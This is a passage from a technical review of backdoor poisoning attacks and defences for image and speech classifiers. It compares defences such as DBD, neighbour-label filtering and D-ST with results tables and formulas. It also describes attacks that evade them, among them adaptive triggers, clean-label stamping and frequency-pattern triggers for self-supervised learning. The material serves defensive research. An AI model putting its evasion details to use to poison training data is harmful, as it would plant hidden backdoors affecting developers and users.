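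Attack success rates stayed low when Huang and colleagues varied the conditions. They moved the BadNets square to five positions and changed its size from one pixel to sixteen, and the attack succeeded at most 1.41% of the time. When they replaced SimCLR with MoCo-V2 or BYOL, two other self-supervised methods, the rate was at most 1.30%. On photographs of 30 people's faces, with a different network, no attack exceeded 0.17%. They also report that the defence still worked at a poisoning rate of 20%. SCLBD's *DBD*, the public code for the method, lists another run with rates of 0.88% for BadNets and 0.31% for the blended attack, compared with 1.73% for the blended attack in the earlier run of the same method.

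### Two explanations, one experiment

Huang and colleagues argue that the defence works for two reasons: the strong alterations in SimCLR damage the trigger so that the extractor cannot learn it, and without labels, nothing connects the trigger to the target class. Their main evidence is an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which they removed or replaced parts of the defence.

| Variant | Clean accuracy | BadNets | Blended | Label-consistent | WaNet |
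|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full defence, but with a supervised extractor | 81.91–93.66% | 100% | 99.93% | 98.50% | 98.40% |
| Frozen SimCLR extractor, head trained with cross-entropy | 80.29–82.25% | 5.20% | 12.19% | 5.87% | 9.48% |
| Frozen SimCLR extractor, head trained with symmetric loss | 81.15–82.34% | 5.12% | 6.24% | 5.43% | 7.08% |
| The same, with the head then tuned on the clean pool | 77.44–78.94% | 4.02% | 3.70% | 1.44% | 5.87% |
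| Full defence | 91.20–92.41% | 0.96% | 1.73% | 0.34% | 0.39% |

The first row shows that the extractor matters most. Filtering and semi-supervised training fail if the features already contain the backdoor, because the poisoned images then fit their false labels and pass the filter. The last row shows that training the whole network on both pools recovers most of the lost accuracy. In the middle rows, the network misclassifies about 18% of images, and these ordinary mistakes account for about 2 points of the 5%.

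However, the experiment cannot separate the two proposed causes. Unlike the SimCLR extractor, the supervised extractor uses labels, but it also trains with milder alterations (only crops and flips) and optimises a different loss. Isolating the effect of the alterations would require training SimCLR with weak ones or a supervised network with SimCLR's strong ones. Huang and colleagues did neither, and their claim that the trigger becomes unlearnable is an inference.

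Other results suggest that removing the labels matters more. The blended picture and the WaNet warp cover the whole image, so no crop removes them, yet DBD stopped both. Gao and colleagues also tested a strong alteration with the labels left in place, using CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. On CIFAR-10, five of six attacks still had success rates above 99%, and CutMix stopped only the label-consistent one. CutMix differs from SimCLR's mixture of crops, colour changes and blur, so the comparison is indirect, but it shows that strong alteration alone can fail badly when the labels link the trigger to a class.

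The label-free features may also have carried some trace of the trigger. For the blended attack, the success rate fell from 12.19% to 6.24% when the head's loss changed, while clean accuracy hardly moved. A head can respond to a trigger only if the features carry some trace of it. The t-SNE plots are consistent with this, since a frog image stamped with the trigger can lie among the other frogs and still differ from them slightly in some consistent direction.

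In the label-consistent attack, the poisoned images scatter when the network trains without labels, even though they all come from the target class. Huang and colleagues suggest this happens because the attacker makes small pixel changes before adding the trigger, and to a network these changes make the images resemble various other classes.

### An adaptive attack on one extractor

Huang and colleagues then took the attacker's side. A group of poisoned images that stays together in the label-free features, and whose members all have the label "cat", would be easy for the head to fit and would slip into the clean pool. They therefore searched for a trigger pattern $\Delta$ that creates such a group:

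$$\min_{\Delta}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{x} d\big(\phi(G(x)),\,c\big)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} d(c,\,c_j).$$

The sum on the left runs over the $M$ images to be poisoned, $c$ is the mean of their features once $G$ has added the trigger, $c_j$ is the mean for clean class $j$, and $d$ is Euclidean distance. The first term pulls the features of the triggered images together, and the second moves them as a group away from every class. The attacker could see the entire clean dataset and change every pixel, even if that made the picture unrecognisable. The attack succeeded 99.70% of the time without a defence and 1.02% of the time with DBD.

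The attack's failure is weaker evidence for the defence than the attacker's broad powers suggest. The attacker fitted the pattern to a single SimCLR extractor they had trained, while the defender trains another from a new random start. Huang and colleagues think this is probably why the attack failed. An attacker who expected this could optimise the pattern against many extractors at once, or retrain them on the poisoned data during the search. The attack's objective also had no term for the filter or MixMatch.

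A trigger that Gao and colleagues designed to defeat their own defence, which tracks how quickly each image's loss falls, worked better against DBD. They searched for a pattern with small gradients on poisoned images and large ones on clean images, and they too fitted it to a single model. When each pixel could change by at most 16 of its 255 levels, the attack succeeded 0.8% of the time against DBD. At 32 levels it succeeded 99.9% of the time, and clean accuracy was 91.7%, high enough not to raise suspicion.

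### Failures in other groups' tests

Gao and colleagues also tested DBD against six existing attacks on four datasets. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs, and VGGFace2 contains images of faces. The reflection attack adds what looks like a reflection in a window. The input-aware attack, which Nguyen and Tran introduced in 2020, uses a generator network to make a different trigger for every image. The cells give the attack success rate against DBD.

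| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet subset | VGGFace2 subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.8% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Blended | 0.7% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.7% |
| WaNet | 0% | 0% | 9.8% | 0.8% |
| Input-aware | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Reflection | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Label-consistent | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% |

When the defence fails, it fails completely, and the failures have no simple relationship to the trigger. The blended result on the ImageNet subset contradicts Huang and colleagues, who reported 0.16% for the same kind of trigger at the same strength and poisoning rate. Both groups used 30 classes, but each drew its own random subset. Gao and colleagues also ran SimCLR for 1,000 epochs, ten times as long as the original defence. Longer pretraining might give the extractor time to learn a faint pattern, but neither group tested this.

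Gao and colleagues argue that the second stage, which trains the head on the whole poisoned dataset for ten epochs, risks planting the backdoor. As evidence, they report that the "split rate" of poisoned images in the clean pool peaked at 9.2% under the input-aware attack, compared with 1.1% for their own method. The 9.2% would be about 230 images if it is a share of the 2,500 poisoned images, or 2,300 if it is a share of the pool.

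Their explanation is incomplete, though. In the original ablation, a head trained on all the poisoned labels acquired little or no backdoor from four attacks. For the head to learn the input-aware trigger, the frozen features must have represented it more clearly, so the failure began in the first stage. Another of their results supports this. When they relabelled each image containing an input-aware trigger as the class after its own, rather than giving every such image the same label, DBD held the attack to a 0.2% success rate on CIFAR-10. If the features do reveal the trigger, a head can easily learn to predict one class whenever the trigger is present, but not to predict a different class depending on the image's own class.

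Wang, Karami and colleagues found that DBD can fail when more images are poisoned. With 1,000 poisoned images, or 5,000 for WaNet, DBD kept the success rates of all four of their attacks at or below 1.5%, better than their own method did. One of these, an additive attack, changes pixels by 3 of 255 levels in a chessboard pattern too faint to see. As they added this pattern to more images, the attack's success rate against DBD approached 100% and DBD's clean accuracy dropped. So the original result at 20% poisoning doesn't extend to every trigger.

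They suspect the repeated filtering. If a few poisoned images enter the clean pool, the network may learn the trigger from them, which would lower the loss on other poisoned images and let more of them into the pool in the next epoch. This would also explain why the rates are nearly always close to 0% or 100%. Their own method filters once and stayed effective up to 10% poisoning, but it differs from DBD in other ways, including how it relabels images and trains the final classifier, so the comparison doesn't prove that repeated filtering was at fault.

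Both groups were promoting rival defences, so they may not have run DBD carefully. Gao and colleagues used its default settings but searched for the best settings for three other competitors. But rivals have also confirmed DBD's strengths. *Training with More Confidence* (2022), which proposes another training method, measured attack success rates of 0.95% to 1.96% for DBD against six attacks on CIFAR-10, and *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) found that DBD had the lowest attack success rate against WaNet of all the defences compared. However, *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (2023) claims a large advantage over DBD in both accuracy and attack success rate.

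The shared benchmark *BackdoorBench* (2024) includes DBD and lists the poisoned dataset as the method's only input, which confirms that DBD needs no trusted clean examples. The benchmark is not fully independent, however, because Baoyuan Wu, who co-authored DBD, was also first author of the benchmark's 2022 edition.

### Computing cost

Gao and colleagues timed DBD at 45,850 seconds on CIFAR-10, nearly 13 hours, compared with 3,200 seconds for anti-backdoor learning. SimCLR took 30,000 seconds of DBD's time, training the classifier head took 80, and MixMatch took 15,770. On the ImageNet subset, DBD took 223,100 seconds, or 62 hours, compared with 3,855 seconds for anti-backdoor learning.

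These figures include the 1,000 epochs of SimCLR. At the original 100 epochs, the first stage on CIFAR-10 would take about 3,000 seconds and the whole defence 18,850, still almost six times as long as anti-backdoor learning. This estimate is close to the average of 18,988 seconds reported in *Training with More Confidence*, although the hardware may have differed. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) still uses DBD as a baseline and also describes it with 1,000 epochs.

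Anti-backdoor learning takes longer than the time for a single run suggests, because Gao and colleagues tried six values of one setting for each attack. Six runs would take 19,200 seconds, about the same as one run of the original DBD. Gao and colleagues could also shorten the third stage of DBD from 190 epochs to 25 by replacing its filter with their adaptive splitting, with a reported attack success rate below 4%.

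### What the trigger and the clean pool must be like

DBD works only if the random alterations disrupt the trigger, or at least if training does little to make the extractor represent it. Huang and colleagues did not test attacks on self-supervised learning because, they argued, such attackers need to control more than the data. Later attacks have required control of only the data, and *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) describes one that exploits the random alterations.

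The defence also requires that the half of the data with the lowest loss contain almost no poison. The first split achieved this in the original tests. Its clean pool of 25,000 images included 8 poisoned ones under BadNets, 6 under the blended attack, 38 under WaNet and 13 under the label-consistent attack. A random half would have contained about 625 under the label-consistent attack and 1,250 under each of the others. In the same comparison, activation clustering removed every poisoned image under BadNets and the blended attack but none under WaNet or the label-consistent attack.

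The clean pool is pure more because the filter discards so many images than because it detects poison precisely. Under BadNets, the 2,250 highest-loss images labelled "cat" included only about 1,580 of the 2,500 poisoned ones, so deleting just those would have left more than 900. For the label-consistent attack, the loss hardly helps within the target class. Of the 2,250 cats with the highest loss, 33% were poisoned, compared with 25% expected from random selection. Only 13 poisoned cats reached the clean pool, so either the pool must have contained few cats of any kind or poisoned ones must have been rare among the cats with the lowest loss.

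The defender has to guess how large a share to keep, because the right value depends on the unknown poisoning rate. Huang and colleagues found that keeping 30% still gave fairly high accuracy, but warned that a very large share could let in enough poison to recreate the backdoor. BackdoorBench's *defense.dbd*, which documents its version of the method, describes the threshold as a presupposed ratio of poisoned data that users should choose carefully.

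## Sorting the data once before final training, 2022 to 2023

DBD sorts the training images again after every epoch, using the network it is still training, so a bad split can lead to a worse one. Wang, Karami and colleagues suspected that this feedback caused DBD's failures at high poison counts, so they sort the images only once. They train a ResNet-18 extractor on the suspect images with SimCLR for 1,000 epochs, then compare each image's label with the labels of images that have similar features. A stamped frog image labelled "cat" should lie among other frog images, most of them unaltered by the attacker. They then train a new classifier on the sorted data.

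### Checking a label against its neighbours

One version of the check is a nearest-neighbour vote. For each image, it finds the $k$ images with the most similar features and counts their labels. The defender accepts the image if its own label is the most common one and rejects it otherwise. Wang and colleagues set $k$ to half the number of images in a class, or 2,500 on CIFAR-10, because they found smaller values less accurate.

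Most of their tests used 1,000 poisoned images. If these come evenly from the nine other classes, about 111 of the 5,000 frogs are labelled "cat". A stamped frog whose neighbours are a typical sample of frogs then gets about 56 votes for "cat" and 2,444 for "frog". The large $k$ probably also helps when stamped images lie close together. With $k = 50$, a tight group of 51 stamped images could all keep their false labels, because the 50 nearest neighbours of each would be the other images in the group. With $k = 2{,}500$, the 1,000 poisoned images can supply at most 40% of the votes.

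The other version replaces the vote with an "energy" score for each class. It uses the vector $z$ from SimCLR's projection head, which this method keeps. If $I_c$ is the set of all other images with the label $c$, the score of image $i$ for that class is

$$S_c(z_i)=\log\frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{k\in I_c}\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}{\sum_{k'\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_{k'}/\tau)}.$$

The defender predicts the class with the highest score and accepts the image if this matches its label. The denominator is the same for every class, so the comparison depends on the average of $\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)$ over the images with each label. Close images count for much more than distant ones. Because the score is an average, the target class gains nothing from the extra images the attacker has added to it.

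Suppose $\tau = 0.5$ and a stamped frog has similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to three images labelled "frog". Its similarities to three images labelled "cat" are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the closest of these is another stamped frog. The averages are 5.02 for "frog" and 2.76 for "cat", so the scores are −1.54 and −2.14. The defender therefore rejects the label "cat", even though one of the two closest images is labelled "cat".

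### Why 32 poisoned images are too many

The table shows what each step contributed against BadNets with 1,000 poisoned images, using the nearest-neighbour vote.

| Steps applied | Clean images left after filtering | Poisoned images left after filtering | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 94.19% |
| Filtering | 88.95% | 3.2% | 68.9% | 91.94% |
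| Relabelling | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 94.06% |
| Filtering and relabelling | 88.95% | 3.2% | 4.2% | 92.37% |
| Both, with an autoencoder in place of SimCLR | 22.31% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 51.15% |

The filter caught 968 of the 1,000 poisoned images. The other 32 made up less than 0.1% of the accepted set, which also contained about 43,600 clean images, but the attack still succeeded 68.9% of the time. The filter also rejected about 5,400 clean images, 85% of all its rejections, but clean accuracy fell by only 2.25 points.

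Accepting a poisoned image therefore does much more harm than rejecting a clean one. If the filter rejects a clean frog, the network can still learn what frogs look like from thousands of others. The 32 poisoned images all train the network to associate the trigger with "cat", and no accepted image shows the trigger with a different label because only poisoned images contain it.

Wang and colleagues deal with the remaining images by adding others that contradict them. If the check rejects an image but predicts another class with high confidence, the defender relabels the image with that class and returns it to the training set. Confidence is the share of neighbours with the winning label for the vote, and the highest class score for the energy method.

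The defender doesn't know how many images are poisoned, so the method cannot relabel a fixed number of them. Instead, it relabels rejected images whose confidence is above the 80th percentile among accepted images. If 80% of accepted images have a winning share of 0.93 or less, a rejected frog with a share of 0.95 gets the label "frog", while one with 0.85 remains rejected. This rule sets the threshold automatically, but Wang and colleagues warn that the results are sensitive to the threshold and that relabelling introduces some false labels.

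Their results do not include the number of poisoned images that came back with new labels, but it can be roughly estimated. If the 968 rejected ones had the same spread of confidence as the accepted images, about a fifth of them, or 194, would return with a new and usually correct label, about six times as many as the remaining 32 poisoned images. By the same estimate, about 800 poisoned images would keep the label "cat" under relabelling alone, which helps explain why it did so little.

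### How much depends on the features

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short vector and reconstructs the image from it. It also learns without labels, but two images can have similar vectors just because they share colours or backgrounds. When Wang and colleagues used an autoencoder in place of SimCLR, the check rejected more than three quarters of the clean images, and the final classifier was right only about half the time, although the attack success rate was as low as with SimCLR. Ignoring the labels is therefore not enough for a useful filter, because the features must also group images by what they show.

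With SimCLR features, the two versions of the check kept the success rates of four attacks between 1.3% and 4.9%, with clean accuracy between 91.25% and 92.37%. With activation clustering on the same data, the additive attack still succeeded 100% of the time. The blended attack in these tests was easier to stop than one that blends a picture over the whole image, because it mixed in only a 3-by-3-pixel patch. On MNIST, the vote kept the success rates of the additive and blended attacks below 1%, but BadNets still succeeded 9.3% of the time.

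Accepting only images that passed both versions did not improve the results, because the two mostly accepted the same images. The remaining errors therefore seem to come more from the features than from how the check uses them. Sorting also lowers accuracy when there is no attack. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 94.45% without the vote and 91.71% with it, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a defender first test whether the data is poisoned.

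The method still worked with 5,000 poisoned images, or 10% of the training set. If these come evenly from nine classes, about 11% of the frogs are labelled "cat", and a typical stamped frog still gets nearly nine tenths of its votes for "frog". An attacker who draws all the poisoned images from one class needs far fewer. Relabelling 2,500 frogs, 5% of the training set, would tie the vote even if the trigger had no effect on the features. With a few hundred more, the defender would start accepting stamped frogs and rejecting clean ones.

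Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the defence and the whole training set, but not the extractor the defender will train. This attacker trains a substitute extractor with the same architecture and searches for a patch $u$ that moves triggered images toward the target class:

$$\min_u\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_x \lVert z(G_u(x))-\bar z_t\rVert.$$

The sum runs over the $M$ images from other classes, $G_u$ adds the patch, and $\bar z_t$ is the mean feature vector of the target class. If the search succeeds, a frog image with the patch has cat images as neighbours in feature space, so its false label passes the check. The table gives attack success rates.

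| Patch size in pixels | No defence | Nearest-neighbour vote | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 96.1% | 9.1% | 7.1% |
| 7 × 7 | 100% | 11.8% | 32.3% |
| 11 × 11 | 99.9% | 33.4% | 37.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the method is robust even to these attacks. That conclusion is too favorable for the largest patch, which covers 12% of the image and still makes the classifier assign more than a third of triggered images to the target class under the energy score. The attacker also fitted the patch to only one substitute extractor, and a patch fitted to several might transfer better to the defender's extractor.

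### Spoken commands

*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to recordings of spoken commands. The attacker adds a sound, such as a clap, to 10% of the recordings in one class and relabels them as another class. The paper was published in December 2023, although a copy was posted online in 2026.

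The features come from DINO (short for "distillation with no labels"). DINO trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network on different excerpts of the same recording, while the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. Unlike SimCLR, it has no negative pairs, so it never explicitly pushes different recordings apart. The defender groups the features using k-means and linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate groups. The defender then keeps only the recordings whose label is the most common one in their cluster.

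In the main test, filtering removed 99.72% of the poisoned recordings and 5.50% of the clean ones. The attack success rate fell from 99.75% to 0.25%, and accuracy rose from 86.91% to 91.37%. On unpoisoned data, filtering reduced accuracy from 94.56% to 93.76%.

The results were worse for some other sounds. With a dog's bark as the trigger, the filter removed 97.56% of the poisoned examples, but the attack still succeeded 22.06% of the time. Thebaud and colleagues found that a few dozen poisoned examples were enough to raise the success rate sharply, as in the image experiments. The defence had no relabelling step to counteract the poisoned examples that the filter missed.

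Raising the clap's volume setting from 10% to 50% mattered more. The filter then removed only 0.02% of the poison, and the attack succeeded 99.51% of the time. The loud clap probably dominated the label-free features, grouping the poisoned recordings into clusters where the attacker's label was the most common, so the features could not expose it as false.

Thebaud and colleagues also tried filtering only one class, assuming the attacker had targeted only one. This reduced the loss of clean recordings to between 0.25% and 1.47%. In one test, however, the defence presumably picked the wrong class, and the attack succeeded 97.53% of the time, compared with 0.25% when they filtered every class.

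### When the poisoned label is correct

All these checks look for labels that disagree with those of similar examples. In a clean-label attack, an image of a cat stamped with the trigger keeps the label "cat". If its features still resemble those of a cat, its neighbours have the same label and the check accepts it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, also describes clean-label poison as defeating simple label checks. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Thebaud and colleagues reports a test against such an attack. Clean-label attacks can also work on speech systems. In *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems*, Li, Joshi and colleagues (2024) poisoned 10% of the training data for a system that interprets spoken language, left every label correct, and reached an attack success rate of 99.8%.

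Evidence conflicts on where clean-label poison lies in self-supervised features. In plots by Huang and colleagues, the label-consistent images lay close to others of their true class, so a neighbour check would not flag them. Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić (2024), in *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning*, also used SimCLR on CIFAR-10 but found that the same kind of attack moved the images away from all the clean ones. They attribute this to the pixel changes Turner and colleagues used to make the images harder to recognise. Each group trained its own extractor and judged from two-dimensional maps of the features, which can distort distances.

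Even if the images do move away, a vote may miss them. Stamped cats in a separate group are all still labelled "cat", so a vote among them can confirm that label. Sabolić and colleagues therefore use two tests. One checks whether an image fits another class better than its own, and the other checks whether it fits none of the classes. The second can flag a poisoned image even when its label is correct.

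Chen, Wu and Wang (2022) measured this more directly in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*. They trained an extractor with SimCLR on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, then trained a head on all the given labels. The label-consistent attack succeeded 10.76% of the time, but SIG, another clean-label attack, which adds faint, regular stripes to images of the target class, succeeded 99.02%. Two blended attacks, which are dirty-label, succeeded more than 99.9% of the time, although Huang and colleagues had measured only 12.19% for a blended attack in a similar test.

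SimCLR had therefore left traces of these patterns in the features. The 10% poisoning rate, twice the rate Huang and colleagues used, may have contributed. If the 10% is a share of the whole training set, the clean-label attacks altered all 5,000 images of the target class.

### Sorting by sensitivity to image changes

The defence proposed by Chen, Wu and Wang, called D-ST (for "distinguishment and secure training"), also sorts the data once but does not look for wrong labels. It begins with the opposite of label-free features. The defender trains a network on all the given labels for a few epochs, so that it learns the backdoor, and then measures how far each image's features move when the image changes:

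$$\Delta(x)=\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(r(x))\rVert^2.$$

Here $r(x)$ is the image after a rotation and another geometric distortion. In a backdoored network, the features of a stamped frog depend mostly on the trigger. The rotation disrupts the trigger, so the features move back toward those of other frogs. A clean frog still looks like a frog after the rotation, so its features move less. For example, if the stamped frog's features go from (5, 0) to (1, 3), $\Delta$ is 25, while a clean frog whose features go from (0, 4) to (0.5, 3.5) has a $\Delta$ of 0.5. The measure can also detect a stamped cat with the correct label, if the network has learned to rely on the trigger.

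The defender places the 20% of images with the smallest movement in the clean pool and treats the 5% with the largest as poisoned. On CIFAR-10, this puts 10,000 images in the clean pool and 2,500 in the presumed poison, leaving 37,500 uncertain. In the tests, 5,000 images were poisoned, so the presumed poison could contain at most half of them. The missed images do little harm as long as they stay out of the clean pool.

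The defender then trains a new extractor with what Chen, Wu and Wang call semi-supervised contrastive learning. For the 40,000 images outside the clean pool, the loss is the ordinary contrastive one, which uses no labels. For the clean pool, it also pulls together different images with the same label. Finally, the defender trains the head on the clean pool $D_c$ and the presumed poison $D_p$, using the loss

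$$L=-\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\log p_y(x)+\frac{\lambda}{|D_p|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\log p_y(x).$$

The first term makes the head fit the labels in the clean pool. The second makes it unlearn the labels of the presumed poison, as in anti-backdoor learning. Chen, Wu and Wang set $\lambda$ to 0.001 because larger values reduced accuracy.

They compared three ways of training the extractor and trained the head with this loss each time. In the table, the ranges in the second column cover five dirty-label attacks, and those in the last column cover all seven attacks.

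| Labels used to train the extractor | Attack success rate, dirty-label | SIG | Label-consistent | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.65% | 0% | 4.88% | 83.02–85.63% |
| All | 0–0.73% | 99.77% | 98.34% | 92.98–94.67% |
| Clean pool only (D-ST) | 0–2.05% | 0% | 6.40% | 89.22–93.72% |

The head's loss was enough to sort the data under the dirty-label attacks, even when the extractor had learned from all the false labels. For the two clean-label attacks, the extractor also had to be free of the attacker's influence. Using labels only from the clean pool kept the attack success rate low and regained most of the accuracy lost by ignoring labels.

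In the same CIFAR-10 tests, attacks succeeded an average of 1.21% of the time against D-ST and between 75.21% and 100% of the time against DBD. Baoyuan Wu co-wrote both papers, so careless testing by a rival group is unlikely to explain DBD's failure. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, D-ST's average attack success rate was 0.05%, but its clean accuracy was 67.79%, more than three points below that of an extractor trained on all the labels.

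*Two Sides of the Same Coin*, which proposes a competing defence, later confirmed only some of D-ST's results. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, D-ST held the success rate of BadNets to 0.01% at 10% poisoning and that of the label-consistent attack to 0.26% at 5%. At 10% poisoning, the blended attack still succeeded 55.48% of the time and WaNet 99.72%. Chen, Wu and Wang had excluded WaNet from their own tests because its original version requires control of training.

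The poisoned images left in the clean pools help explain these failures. Under WaNet, about 3,800 of the 5,000 poisoned images ended up in the clean pool, possibly because a smooth warp survives a rotation better than a small patch does. Under the blended attack, only about 70 did, or 0.44% of the pool, but that was enough for the attack to succeed more than half the time. The number of poisoned images is not the only factor, since the input-aware attack left about 540 in the pool but succeeded only 22% of the time.

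D-ST also depended heavily on the size of the network. When *Two Sides of the Same Coin* repeated the tests with a much smaller network, the attack success rate averaged 82.87%. Under BadNets, 9.96% of the clean pool was poisoned, almost exactly the share random selection would give. The paper attributes this to the small network not having learned the ordinary task well enough when the defender sorted the data. The features of clean images would then also change a lot under rotation, removing the difference that D-ST relies on.

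## Poisoning self-supervised learning itself, 2021 to 2026

In the worked case, the 2,500 stamped images come from nine classes, so without labels nothing connects the square with cats. If the attacker instead stamps 2,500 correctly labeled cat images, the square appears only in pictures of cats, and deleting the labels doesn't remove that connection.

Contrastive learning can learn to associate the square with cats. Its loss rewards features that two altered copies of an image share and that other images in the batch lack. In a stamped cat image, both the cat and the square provide such features, and the square is easier to detect because it always looks the same. Since the square occurs only alongside cats, the extractor's features for the two can point in similar directions. If the attacker later stamps a frog image, its features move toward those of cats. Fitting a new head on verified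 clean images doesn't help, because the head correctly learns that this region of the feature space contains cats.

### Stamping a single category

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, tested a backdoor attack on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They pasted a coloured 50-by-50-pixel square at a random position on half the images of one target class (about 650 images, or 0.5% of the training set) and trained an extractor on the whole set without labels. They then fitted a classifier on clean labelled images amounting to 1% of the training set, and stamped the square on all 5,000 test images. The table shows how many of the 4,950 test images from the other 99 classes the classifier assigned to the target class, averaged over ten pairs of class and square.

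| Self-supervised method | Trained on clean images | Trained on poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 (9%) |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 (29%) |
| MSF | 13 | 830 (17%) |
| Masked autoencoder | 13 | 82 (2%) |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 (1%) |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 (1%) |

MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF all train the network to give similar features to altered copies of one image. The other methods use different tasks. A masked autoencoder fills in hidden parts of an image, RotNet predicts how far an image has been turned, and Jigsaw puts shuffled tiles in order. Saha and colleagues think this difference explains the results, but there are other possible reasons. RotNet and Jigsaw learned poor features, reaching a clean accuracy of only about 20%, against 50% to 60% for MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF. The masked autoencoder reached 64%, but Saha and colleagues tuned its whole network on the clean images, which may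 also have weakened the backdoor.

The counts varied widely around these averages. Under BYOL, they ranged from 289 for vacuum cleaners to 3,682 for gas masks, about three quarters of the images. Under MSF, they ranged from 14 to 2,520.

Further experiments with MoCo v2 narrowed down what the attack needs. When only one of the two copies of a stamped image contained the square, the count fell from 461 to 52. When Saha and colleagues stamped 6,500 images drawn from all the classes, ten times as many as before, the poison lowered accuracy on stamped test images by only about 5 points. They think the network had no single category to associate with the square. A dirty-label attack with its labels removed is similar, because its stamped images also come from many classes. DBD may therefore have done well against BadNets partly because the attacker chose the images to poison a supervised network.

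Later groups found the same attack more effective. At the same poisoning rate on ImageNet-100, *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* measured an average attack success rate of 38.8% over the ten classes. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* measured 33.9% to 70.2% across four contrastive methods, but 24.8% for a supervised network trained on the same poisoned images. Training without labels made the attack more effective on ImageNet-100 but less effective on CIFAR-10, where the success rate was 40.1% to 69.2% for the contrastive methods and 80.9% for the supervised network.

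Huang and colleagues left attacks on self-supervised learning out of their DBD tests, citing three, including this one by Saha and colleagues. They reasoned that such attackers must control more than the data. This is true of BadEncoder, another of the three, in which the attacker tampers with a finished extractor and hands it over. But Saha and colleagues' attacker only has to put images on the web and wait for someone to collect them, without knowing the network or its training settings. Their attack therefore fits DBD's threat model, and the reason for excluding it is wrong.

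### Triggers that survive the alterations

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) looked for a trigger that random cropping and colour changes would not remove. They compared three triggers on CIFAR-10, adding each to 1% of the training images, all from the target class. The table gives attack success rates; guessing would produce about 10%.

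| Trigger | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, always in the same corner | 10.5% | 11.2% | 10.7% |
| Small patch at a random position | 33.2% | 46.2% | 53.1% |
| Frequency pattern (CTRL) | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |

A random crop often cuts off a corner, so the network rarely sees a corner patch in both copies. The comparison also partly separates the effect of strong alterations from that of missing labels, which the DBD experiments could not do. None of these extractors used labels, yet the attack's success depended on whether the trigger survived the alterations.

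Li and colleagues' trigger, CTRL, covers the whole image. The attacker first separates the image's colour from its brightness, because people notice small colour changes less than small brightness changes. A cosine transform then expresses the colour as a sum of waves, and the attacker strengthens two of them before converting the image back. This adds a faint, regular pattern, and nearly any crop contains some of it. SIG's stripes are similar, which may be why SIG worked so well on SimCLR features in Chen, Wu and Wang's tests.

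The attack reached its headline success rate of 99% only when the attacker made the pattern five times as strong at test time as in the training images. The rates in the table come from doubling the strength, which gave only 20.4% to 39.2% on ImageNet-100.

A simplified model shows how the loss links the pattern to the category. Suppose the features of a stamped image are a mixture of the features of the original image, $\phi(x)$, and those of the trigger, $\rho$, with weight $\alpha$ on the trigger. Write $\phi(x^+)$ and $\rho^+$ for the same features in the other altered copy. The similarity that training tries to increase is then

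$$(1-\alpha)^2\,\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x^+)+\alpha^2\,\rho\cdot\rho^+ +\alpha(1-\alpha)\big(\phi(x)\cdot\rho^+ +\rho\cdot\phi(x^+)\big).$$

The last part grows when the trigger's features resemble the cat's. Its two products together carry 50% of the total weight at $\alpha = 0.5$, but only 18% at $\alpha = 0.1$ or $\alpha = 0.9$. The trigger has little effect if it is too faint, and obscures the cat it should be linked to if it is too strong.

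Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the average similarity between a clean image of the target class and a stamped image from another class. Under idealised assumptions about the extractor, it is at least

$$\alpha-\frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 0.04 at $\alpha = 0.1$, peaks at 0.55 near $\alpha = 0.78$, and drops to −0.05 at $\alpha = 0.95$. A falling lower bound does not prove that the similarity itself falls, but their measurements show that it does. As they strengthened the pattern, the share of target-class images among a stamped image's nearest neighbours rose from 0 to 100% and then returned to 0. The attack success rate followed the same course slightly later. In a supervised network, by contrast, it climbs to about 100% and stays there.

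The link also extends to related categories. Li and colleagues trained an extractor on poisoned CIFAR-100 and fitted a classifier for CIFAR-10, which has different classes. The classifier got 55.7% of clean images right but only 20.5% of stamped ones. When the new task lacked the target class "truck", classifiers tended to assign stamped images to similar classes such as "bus" and "pickup truck". Saha and colleagues found the same effect on the full ImageNet, where an attack aimed at Rottweilers also caused stamped images to be classified as Dobermans and other dogs.

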